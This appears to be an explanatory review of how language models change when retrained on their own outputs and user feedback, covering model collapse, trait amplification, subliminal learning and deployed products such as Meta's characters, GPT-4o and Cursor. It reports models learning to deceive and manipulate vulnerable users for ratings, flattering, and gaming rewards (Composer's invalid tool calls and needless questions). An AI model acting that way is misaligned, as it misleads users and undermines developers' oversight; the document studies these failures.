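In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then used the trained model to generate the next 64 tokens after each 64-token passage, which produced an artificial data set as large as the original. They trained the next model on this data set, used that model to generate another, and repeated the process.

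The researchers measured each model's *perplexity* on real articles, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The model trained on real articles had a perplexity of 34, and training on generated text raised this by 20 to 28 points. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model would have assigned the highest probability, along with some text that it would almost never have produced. By the fifth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a sentence about something translated into more than 100 languages.

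Shumailov and colleagues call this process *model collapse*. Rare content disappears early, and later the outputs lose most of their variety and their resemblance to the original data. One cause is that each model trains on only a finite sample of its predecessor's outputs. Suppose 2 percent of an assistant's replies offer a replacement parcel, and each new model exactly reproduces the proportions in a sample of its predecessor's replies. The share drifts at random from one sample to the next until either every reply offers a replacement or none does, and then it stays fixed. The probability that every reply ends up including the offer equals its starting share of 2 percent, so the offer has a 98 percent chance of disappearing.

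For a behavior this common, the process is slow. It takes about 200 generations on average with 1,000 replies per generation, and about 20,000 generations with 100,000 replies. But content expected to appear less than once in a sample will often be missing from the next generation. The limits of the model and training procedure add further errors. Using beam search to write the artificial text probably made the problem worse, since Taori and Hashimoto found it much less stable than sampling.

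### Keeping the original data

When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10 percent of the original articles into each round, the models got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that old data usually do remain available, because new text on the web adds to what was already there. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. Each generation then wrote a new set of the same size, and the next generation learned either from this set alone or from all the sets so far, including the original. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, which is the logarithm of perplexity:

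| Model | First generation | Fourth, all data kept | Fourth, newest data only | Tenth, newest data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, mostly writing its likeliest tokens | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Keeping all the data also makes the training set larger, which could explain the difference by itself. To check this, the researchers had the newest model write a larger set each time, to match the size of the accumulated data. The smallest model's loss still rose to 2.18 by the fourth generation.

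They also prove a result for linear regression. If each round uses only the newest data, the error after n rounds is n times that of the first model. If all data stay, it is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times that of the first model, which never exceeds 1.64. The data from round i make up only 1/i of the pool at that point, so their noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. If the newest model writes the whole enlarged data set each time, the factor is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but without limit. After ten rounds, the three factors are 10, 1.55 and 2.93.

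*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) proves a more general result that agrees with this. Training on the newest outputs avoids collapse only if the sample grows with each generation, and it must grow faster than linearly if the estimates are unbiased. In the regression example, a data set that grows as i^c gives a sum of 1/i^c, which is finite only when c is greater than 1.

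A limit on the error doesn't make the generated data useful. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which a model trained on the accumulated data did worse than one trained on the real data alone. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues experimented with images of faces, the error kept rising even when they kept all the data, though much more slowly, and details such as glasses became rarer. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites theoretical results on both sides, including one in which collapse persists despite mixing in real data, and concludes that each round may need fresh real data. Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "collapse", which Gerstgrasser and colleagues use for errors that grow without limit. By that definition, a model whose error was permanently 64 percent larger would not have collapsed.

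### Keeping only what works

In these experiments, the next model learns from both good and bad outputs, but Corrêa and colleagues tested keeping only the good ones. They used Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, and three kinds of planning puzzle with 1,000 tasks each. The puzzles were Blocksworld (rearranging up to ten stacked blocks), Rovers (planning the work of up to five Mars rovers), and Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets in a maze, where a box can get stuck in a corner).

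Each generation attempted all the tasks. A program checked the plans, and the researchers discarded every attempt that failed. They pooled the successful attempts from all generations so far, kept only the shortest plan for each task, and trained the next generation to imitate these. The numbers of solved tasks, averaged over three runs, were:

| Puzzle | Original model | Generation 1 | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Increase |
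|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52 | 110 | 149 | 154 | 196% |
| Rovers | 41 | 131 | 207 | 206 | 401% |
| Sokoban | 33 | 58 | 80 | 97 | 196% |

The fifth generation still failed at least 79 percent of the tasks in every puzzle, but its improvement went beyond tidier formatting. The original model's Blocksworld plans mostly had at most 20 steps, while many of the fifth generation's had up to 35. Most of the gain came from discarding failed attempts. When the researchers kept them, the fifth generation solved only 79 Blocksworld tasks, even though it trained on 4,017 attempts instead of 356. Corrêa and colleagues continued some runs for ten generations and saw no sign of collapse.

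The experiment tested every generation of the model on the same tasks that had supplied its training data, so the results don't show how well it would solve new ones. However, the model wasn't simply repeating stored answers. The fifth generation's training data contained correct plans for 356 Blocksworld tasks, but it solved only 154 on average.

As explained earlier, imitating only the successes is equivalent to REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, apart from the size of each step. Corrêa and colleagues extend this proof to the pooled data. If a share λ of the examples comes from an older model π_old, then training the current model π on them is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to giving each successful attempt y at task x the reward

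(1 − λ) + λ × π_old(y | x) / π(y | x)

With λ = 0.5, a plan that both models are equally likely to write receives 1, and a plan that the older model was four times as likely as the newer one to write receives 2.5. Pooling old successes therefore also rewards the habits of earlier models.

The experiment rewarded valid plans, preferably short ones. When users do the selecting, nobody writes the reward down, and Corrêa and colleagues warn that it could work against a developer's safety training. For example, if people mostly shared replies in which a model ignored one of its restrictions, training on those replies would teach its successor to ignore the restriction despite its safety training. Biases in what people select could also build up over the generations. The experiment doesn't test either concern, because a program did the selecting and made no mistakes about which plans were valid.

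### Traits that hold, fade or grow

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied what happens to a model's habits when nobody selects for them. They gave models one of seven traits by training them on a small set of examples:

- flattery (sycophancy)
- hopelessness
- contempt for people
- superstitious optimism
- a mystical, emotional tone
- bad financial advice, as an example of misalignment
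- pessimism about Nvidia's shares

Each model then wrote the training examples for the next one. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait and the coherence of the answers from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

When each round trained the original model to imitate chat replies from the previous round's model, traits usually held steady or faded. With enough examples, a mystical tone lasted for 20 rounds at about the same strength. A few runs amplified a trait, but small changes could reverse the result. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that started with 24 examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. When the models wrote and learned from free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials amplified a trait.

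Roe and colleagues also repeated chat runs that had amplified a trait. When they kept the same first model but used new random numbers afterwards, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait again, compared with 1 of 170 when they also retrained the first model.

Preference training gave a different result. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. In each round, the preferred replies came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, which had never been given the trait. When training continued from the latest model's weights, superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew strongly under many settings, contempt for people grew moderately, and bad financial advice barely grew. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

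The reason may be that a single round can change a model only by a limited amount. Suppose a flattering reply starts with a probability of 1 percent and each round triples its odds. Five rounds that build on one another raise the probability to 71 percent, while five rounds that each start from the original model all end at about 3 percent. If this explanation is right, restarting gives less protection when rounds are longer. A trait grew in only one restarted setup, in which Roe and colleagues combined a large data set with a learning rate that stayed high, and the growth stopped after the second round.

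Carrying over the weights isn't enough to make a trait grow. When the researchers continued training the latest model on documents without any preferences, no trait grew significantly.

Amplification often made the models less coherent. One superstitious model eventually wrote mostly strings of lucky emojis, and a hopeless one repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural deterrent, because developers are unlikely to keep a model that has stopped making sense. But in their own experiments, some flattering models remained fluent while praising users for stopping their medication. In preference training, coherence scores often stayed high as the trait grew, although sentences became much shorter.

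The setup assumes that people always prefer the newest model, and no users chose the preferred replies. The original model lacked the trait, so the pairs consistently favored replies that showed it. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that users might turn against a trait once it becomes extreme. The experiment therefore shows what steady pressure toward a trait can do, but not how often users apply such pressure.

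### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass a trait to another model through data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher instructs a teacher model to love cats and has it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removes everything except numbers. A student model trained on these lists then names cats as its favorite animal more often, although it never received the instruction.

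In the experiments in "Subliminal Learning", a teacher model passed its traits to a student only when the two shared a base model or behaved very similarly. "Subliminal Learning" also proves that if both start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the loss used to train the teacher.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed such a trait for ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had it continue number lists, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists that contained only digits and punctuation. Each copy wrote the lists used to train the next. When asked to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls every time, its successor 55.6 percent of the time, and the tenth generation 21.1 percent. The original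 model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

A model could also carry the trait without showing it. The models had been trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and when Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth generation never mentioned owls. The models' activations, however, were still shifted in the direction that training on owls had produced. When the researchers added a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model, the original model mentioned owls in about 19 percent of answers, even without the system prompt. A developer who tests only what a successor writes in one setting could therefore miss an inherited trait. The internal test is hard to use in practice because it required models that the researchers had deliberately given the trait.

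The slow decline may not be typical. Vo and colleagues trained eight owl-loving models with different random seeds, and the share of their lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. They chose two of the three lineages because this share was high.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of this correction and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. Without this training, Qwen chose wolves 8.9 percent of the time. In the strongest case with the default prompt, a student of a teacher that favored wolves chose them 50.4 percent of the time, but this fell to 12.9 percent when the researchers removed the prompt for the test.

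Corrêa, Roe, Vo and their colleagues all used LoRA too, so their results may also change when developers train all of a model's weights. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI models that they trained through the company's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which method it uses.

Traits can also pass through ordinary language, which is a less artificial test than numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a trait paraphrased ordinary sentences, and GPT-4.1 nano was trained on the paraphrases. Two of the five traits transferred strongly, even though the researchers had filtered the text for any sign of them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student may acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a developer who checks only for the original trait could miss the transfer.

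A developer that deletes every flattering reply from its logs can't be certain that a model trained on them won't flatter. The risk is probably greatest when each new assistant starts from the same base model as the last one.

### Learning to exploit users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, it talked with users played by other language models, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They built four settings in which harmful behavior could earn a good rating:

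| Setting | What simulated users reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking help, with a booking tool that fails out of the user's sight | News that the booking succeeded | To lie about the booking or discourage the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
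| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned it.

In a more realistic version of the therapy chatbot setting, only 2 percent of users rewarded such encouragement, and the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to encourage the harmful wishes of the vulnerable 2 percent and behaved normally with the others. It told them apart by background information in the conversation, which suggested that the vulnerable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the background information left out these traits.

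So few vulnerable users are enough to change the model's behavior because it can gain their good ratings without losing any from other users. Encouraging everyone would please the 2 percent of users who are vulnerable, while advising everyone well would please the other 98 percent. If the model can recognize the vulnerable users, it can encourage only them and please everyone, although this raises the average rating by only two points over advising everyone well.

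One of the two kinds of remedy Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, though they improved the model's scores on public tests of flattery and toxicity. Those tests often failed to detect the problem. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same on the tests as the original model.

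Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of this filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the model still learned clearly harmful behavior from borderline conversations that had passed the filter.

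The simulated users reacted as the researchers had designed them to, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behavior. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead their raters on factual and coding questions. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 showed a milder version of the problem in a real product. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that Meta decided against using predicted user reactions directly as a reward, partly because people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.

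*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds a theoretical explanation. It finds that training can amplify flattery even with unlimited ratings and a reward model that fits them perfectly, because the ratings themselves contain a preference for flattery.

### When the users change too

Users' opinions may also change as they talk with a model, and the next model may then learn from the changed opinions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of N − 1 users who are each estimating the same unknown quantity. In every round, each user makes a new observation of the quantity. The language model combines the users' estimates and reports the result, which the users take into account in their next estimates. They treat this result as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier estimates.

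How much this matters depends on the weight λ₁ that the model gives each user's estimate and the weight λ₂ that each user gives the model's answer. Each time evidence goes from the model to all the users and back, its influence is multiplied by (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂, where N − 1 is the number of users. With 100 users and both weights at 0.12, this factor is 1.44, so the evidence counts about 38 times as much after ten loops. The errors in early observations then outweigh everything the users observe later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to settle on a false value if the factor is above 1, and certain to reach the true one if it is 1 or less.

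With many users, the factor exceeds 1 even if each weight is small. But people may trust a summary of millions of opinions less, relative to its size, than they trust a few friends, and some people check facts elsewhere. The theorem also assumes that nobody corrects for the repetition.

In a simulation, 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano held opinions on questions from an online debating forum. Another copy summarized all their opinions and presented itself as an authority. In one run, the opinions started in two opposing camps, but after 200 rounds nearly all of them were close together. The researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, so the result illustrates how such an authority could bring opinions together but doesn't estimate how strong the effect would be.

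Qiu and colleagues also examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in people's messages fell suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, although in other cases it increased. A new version can attract different people or encourage different uses, so the timing alone doesn't show that the model narrowed anyone's views.

### Why the results differ

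These experiments differ in who selects the training data, where each round of training starts, and what happens to older data:

| Experiment | Selection | Each round starts from | Older data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | None | A pretrained model | None, or 10% of the original | Worse text, or slightly worse |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | None | A new, untrained model | None, or all of it | Worse text, or no decline |
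| Corrêa and colleagues | A program keeps valid, short plans | The original model | Earlier successes | Many more solved tasks |
| Roe and colleagues, imitation | None | Usually the original model | None | Traits mostly hold or fade |
| Roe and colleagues, preferences | The newest model always wins | The latest model, or the original | None | Some traits grow, or mostly don't |
| Vo and colleagues | Numbers only | The original model | None | A hidden trait fades slowly |
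| Williams, Carroll and colleagues | Simulated users' ratings | The latest model | None | Manipulation grows |

Some of the disagreement arises because the experiments measure different things. Shumailov and colleagues measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, while Corrêa and colleagues count the puzzles a model solves. A model could get better at the puzzles and still lose variety in its writing, and neither experiment would show both changes.

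Selection makes the largest difference. Without it, each generation copies the last imperfectly, so rare content and weak traits tend to disappear. Selection favors the same kind of output in every round, and the effects can add up. The comparison between 154 and 79 solved Blocksworld tasks is especially useful because both figures come from the same experiment.

This also limits what restarting each generation from the original model can do. Roe and colleagues recommend restarting as a defense against amplification, and it worked in most of their preference experiments. But in Corrêa and colleagues' detailed setup, every generation also restarts from the original model, and performance still improved from one generation to the next because the selected plans carried the gains forward. (Their main text instead describes each generation as continuing from the last.) A shop that restarts from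 the same base model every month could still produce an increasingly flattering assistant if it trains only on conversations with five-star ratings.

Retaining old text written by people can keep a model close to human writing, but retaining selected replies from earlier assistants preserves those assistants' habits. To get the protection that Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe, the shop should keep the conversations its human staff had with customers before it introduced its first assistant. Saving every assistant's log won't replace those conversations.

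Finally, the source of the preference determines whether growth is an improvement. Corrêa and colleagues' program checked whether a plan worked, while the users in the booking setting could only judge what the assistant told them. In both cases, training reinforced whatever passed the test. If the shop collects its rating at the end of a conversation, a false promise that a parcel will arrive tomorrow may earn five stars. The customer's later complaint will count against the promise only if the engineers link it to that conversation.

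## Products retrained on their own users' conversations

In the laboratory experiments, the researchers, their programs or simulated users decided what the next model would learn from. When companies retrain products on live conversations, real users make some of these decisions, starting with whether a conversation may be used for training.

### Whose conversations enter the log

Most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, as Barrett reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the products that collect conversations to improve their responses. Three of the developers set out their rules in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's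 *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*:

| | Consumer chats | How to keep a chat out | What happens if the user rates a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May enter training unless the user opts out | Opt out, or use a temporary chat | The whole conversation may enter training, even after an opt-out |
| Anthropic | May enter training if the user's setting allows it | Turn the setting off, or use an incognito chat | Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
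| Google | May enter training while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Turn the setting off, or use a temporary chat | With the setting off, Google may still use the last 24 hours of chats |

OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic has the same default, but the commercial version of *Is my data used for model training?* makes an exception for conversations that customers rate or report.

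These rules affect which conversations a log contains. Suppose 1,000 people who have opted out of training each have one conversation with ChatGPT, and ten of them rate a reply. OpenAI may train on those ten conversations but not on the other 990, so the log's only conversations from this group come from people who felt strongly enough to rate a reply. The log also contains few requests from businesses, so it is a poor guide to how a successor would serve them.

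The default setting also affects whose chats are used for training, because people who leave a setting alone differ from people who would volunteer. Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users opted in, and now does so unless they opt out. As part of the same change, announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic began keeping chats for five years instead of 30 days if users allow training, so it can train on conversations with models several generations old.

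Companies can also penalize users for opting out. Starting in summer 2026, Google users who refused to let their search history train AI models lost that history. Google announced on November 30 that it would end this practice, as Smalley reports in *Google to stop blocking search history* (2026).

The policies set out what companies may use. They don't disclose how many conversations a particular model learned from, or how engineers selected them.

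### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

Meta has published much more detail about one product, which lets people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger create AI characters and chat with them. In *CharacterFlywheel*, its researchers describe 15 versions of the underlying model, developed from January 2024 to April 2025. Seven preceded the public launch in July 2024. Each new version goes through roughly the same cycle:

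1. Engineers filter recent conversations for privacy and safety, remove near-duplicates, and allow no character to supply more than 3 percent of the sample.
2. Annotators compare alternative replies, and engineers train reward models on their choices.
3. Candidate models write several new replies to each logged conversation. The best reply enters the training set if the reward model scores it highly enough.
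4. Engineers train Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available Meta model, to imitate the selected replies. They make small corrections with preference training, then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score.
5. A seven-day A/B test compares the result with the current version, usually with 10 percent of traffic in each group.

Step 4 starts from Llama 3.1 every time, so a version doesn't inherit its predecessor's weights. The predecessor still influences the new version through its replies, which are part of the logged conversations that the new version learns to continue.

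Seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised engagement. Meta measures both *breadth*, the average share of the test period's days on which a user engages with the characters, and *depth*, the average amount of engagement among users who engage. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5 percent and depth by 18.2 percent, and version 14 raised them by 8.8 and 11.2 percent.

Depth alone can mislead, because a new model can change who counts as an engaged user. Suppose 50 people chat for ten minutes a week and another 50 for two minutes, for an average of six minutes. If a new model drives away half the light users, the average rises to 7.3 minutes even though nobody chats longer. Breadth would fall in that case, but it rose in versions 11 and 14.

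### How quickly a log goes out of date

One of Meta's A/B tests compared fresh logs with older ones. The researchers continued reinforcement learning on two copies of the same partly trained model, one using conversations with the latest version and the other using conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on the latest conversations scored 10.6 percent higher on depth and 1.6 percent higher on breadth.

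In this kind of training, the model writes only the next reply, and the earlier turns come from the log. If an old version wrote those turns, the new model is trained to continue conversations that it would not have got into itself. This coverage problem probably explains part of the difference. But the newer conversations may also have come from different users with different interests. To separate the two causes, Meta would have had to run an old and a new version side by side and train on conversations from the same week.

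The reward models also did badly on data collected after their training. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of two models agreed with annotators about which of two replies was better. Guessing would give 50. For the static data, annotators judged replies in existing conversations, and for the interactive data they chatted with the characters themselves. The September model was trained only on data up to September 23, 2024, and the December model on all four batches.

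| Test batch | September model, static | December model, static | September model, interactive | December model, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 72.5 | 74.2 | 60.8 | 64.4 |
| October 18 | 57.2 | 73.5 | 50.3 | 63.1 |
| November 18 | 55.8 | 75.4 | 50.0 | 64.8 |
| December 29 | 57.5 | 74.2 | 51.3 | 66.9 |

A reward model fitted to September's data did little better than chance on October's interactive data. The chat model's development may not have been the cause. The reward model's accuracy fell once, in October, and then stayed about the same through December. If it had failed because newer replies were increasingly unlike those it was trained on, its accuracy should have kept falling. The single drop would fit a reward model that had learned details found only in September's data.

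Disagreement between annotators also limits these scores. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8 to about 71 percent on pairs where all three agreed, but from 59 to at most 60.2 percent against the judgment of one randomly chosen annotator. A developer who tested only against single ratings might have concluded that the training barely helped.

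### When the reward model was wrong

Version 12 was the exception among the eight. Its breadth was almost unchanged (+0.05 percent) and its depth fell by 2.9 percent, although the reward model had rated its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time on user conversations. Successful versions usually scored between 50 and 65 percent on that measure. On conversations from internal testing, version 12 scored only 43.7 percent.

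The researchers concluded that training had exploited the reward model's errors. They now treat a large gap between the two scores as a warning, and try to keep the win rate below 65 percent and ideally near 60. They followed this rule for the next three versions, and engagement rose again. But one failure isn't enough to establish where the limit is, and most earlier versions had succeeded without the rule.

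Emoji use also jumped in versions 11 and 12. This can't be the whole reason version 12 failed, because version 11 had one of the largest gains in depth. In another experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They think this happened because language models imitate the style of earlier turns, and the logged conversations contained emojis.

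This would mean that a predecessor's habits can grow in a successor even when the reward model can't detect them. The experiment supports that explanation but doesn't prove it. The reward model may have favored an excited tone, for instance, and excited replies tend to contain emojis. A second run with emojis removed from the earlier turns would have tested the explanation. Meta now cleans the conversations it trains on. It removed or reduced stock phrases such as "OMG" in the imitation data and the reinforcement learning prompts, and repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60 percent.

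The choice of conversations can introduce another bias. Engineers often focus training on conversations where the current model does badly, which they identify by low reward scores. At Meta, long conversations received lower scores regardless of the quality of the replies, so this method selected four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. The researchers switched to selecting conversations where the scores of alternative replies differed most.

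### What a thumbs-up measures

Meta's engineers also trained models to predict how users would react, for example with a thumbs-up or by continuing the conversation within ten minutes. They use two of these predictions to help choose replies for imitation, but not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Besides the tendency of users to give a thumbs-up while saying goodbye, they found three problems:

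- Users often don't react to a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer. The prediction model therefore favors long answers over questions.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs greatly between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The model can predict reactions from the activity without judging the reply.
- The model relies too much on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns, and too little on the latest reply.

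A customer might thank a shop's AI assistant for a refund, ask about opening hours and then click thumbs-up. Training on this conversation would reward the reply about opening hours, even if the customer was rating the help with the refund.

Training that compares several replies to the same message, as GRPO does, removes part of the problem. If the prediction model adds 20 points to every reply in a romantic conversation, the addition cancels out. It doesn't cancel if a reply can change the type of conversation, so a character could raise its predicted score by turning an ordinary chat romantic, without writing anything better. Meta doesn't report that this happened, and it removed the most direct incentive by keeping these predictions out of its reinforcement learning reward.

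### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used user ratings as a direct reward in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the flattery, and then restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly wrong, but their instructions didn't mention flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the update because it gave the favorable test results more weight than the impressions of a few testers.

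The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery. OpenAI's A/B tests measure user ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had added user ratings to the training reward. If users prefer flattery, both the training and the test will favor a flattering model.

OpenAI's explanation is that the added reward weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had held flattery in check. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while predicted ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The main signal alone favors the frank reply. If ratings make up a share w of the total, the frank reply leads by

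(1 − w) × (0.8 − 0.6) − w × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2 − 0.6w

so the flattering reply wins once w exceeds one third. A modest change in the mixture can therefore reverse which reply training favors, even though the main signal itself hasn't changed.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI presents its account as an early assessment in which each change "may have played a part". It reports that memory made flattery worse in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect. Retraining the model with every change except the added reward would be a convincing test, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. The laboratory results on simulated users make it plausible that the ratings contributed, but can't establish how much.

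OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and decided that such problems can block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgment.

### Retraining every two hours

Cursor retrains much more often than Meta or OpenAI describe doing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how it does this for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

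0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent.

Cursor trains Tab with REINFORCE, whose formula is correct on average only for on-policy data, meaning data generated by the current model. Cursor could apply importance weighting to older data, but it prefers to deploy the new model after each update and collect fresh data, which takes one and a half to two hours. If requests arrive at an even rate, Tab handles about 33 million in two hours, so even a short cycle yields a large log. A company with 1,000 conversations a month would collect too little data to use this method.

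Cursor's new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. Cursor doesn't say whether it assigned users to the two models at random.

The log doesn't show whether users would have accepted suggestions that Tab didn't make. If Tab wrongly learns that suggestions in some situation are unwelcome, it will make fewer of them and collect less evidence to correct the mistake. Similarly, a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Random variation in the model's choices helps only while Tab still makes some suggestions in that situation.

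Composer's five-hour retraining cycle draws on billions of tokens of user interactions and includes automated tests before each release. In Jackson and colleagues' A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, code edits remained in users' projects 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response time fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are small, but a lasting edit is a more demanding measure than a thumbs-up because the user has had time to find out whether the code works.

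Frequent retraining reduces the mismatch between the logged behavior and the current model's, but each version starts from the previous version's weights. The experiments on inherited traits suggest that a steady bias in the reward could therefore build up across versions. With up to four releases a day, this could happen within days.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer learned to avoid bad outcomes without doing better work. For example, it issued the invalid tool commands described in the introduction, which Cursor at first discarded from the log. In REINFORCE, discarding a record has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero, which is better than the negative reward for a failed attempt. Unsupported actions have the same advantage when rewards range from −1 to 0.

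In the other case, Composer learned to ask questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its reward. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user removes it. An edit with a 30 percent chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, while a question earns 0. The model will therefore ask whenever an edit is more likely to fail than succeed, even if the user's request is clear.

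Tab's reward deliberately has the same structure, with 0 for staying silent, because an unwanted suggestion only distracts the programmer. But a user who asks Composer for an edit wants the edit, and the reward did not penalize questions that merely postponed it. Composer's rate of edits began to fall sharply, which Cursor noticed through monitoring and corrected by adjusting the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such exploits easier to detect. They point out that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will notice. They also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, and any exploit reveals an error in the reward that engineers can fix.

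That argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, which is difficult to achieve. It didn't in either of Composer's cases. Cursor says it found the needless questions through monitoring, not complaints. To notice the problem, engineers had to be watching the rate of edits, which was separate from the reward.

Monitoring can also expose exploits in simulations. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model that learned mainly from simulated coding sessions, where it could attempt each problem several times. During training, it began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used no tool except the terminal. The engineers noticed and added rewards to discourage such habits.

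The GPT-4o case weakens Cursor's argument further, because the users in the A/B test liked the flawed model. Real use did expose the problem within two days of the full release, but by then the model had reached everyone. How well real use exposes flaws also depends on what users can check. A programmer can run code and see it fail, while someone who has received flattering advice may not learn for months, if ever, that it was bad. Even code can contain a security hole that nobody notices, and an edit with one would count as a success as long as it stayed in the project.

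Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result, which would produce fewer but clearer judgments of finished work. But a single judgment of several hours of work gives little information about which step caused a failure. If a task takes longer than the time between model updates, the model will also have changed before the user judges the work, so the data will no longer be on-policy.

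### Why a few ratings can't stand for everyone

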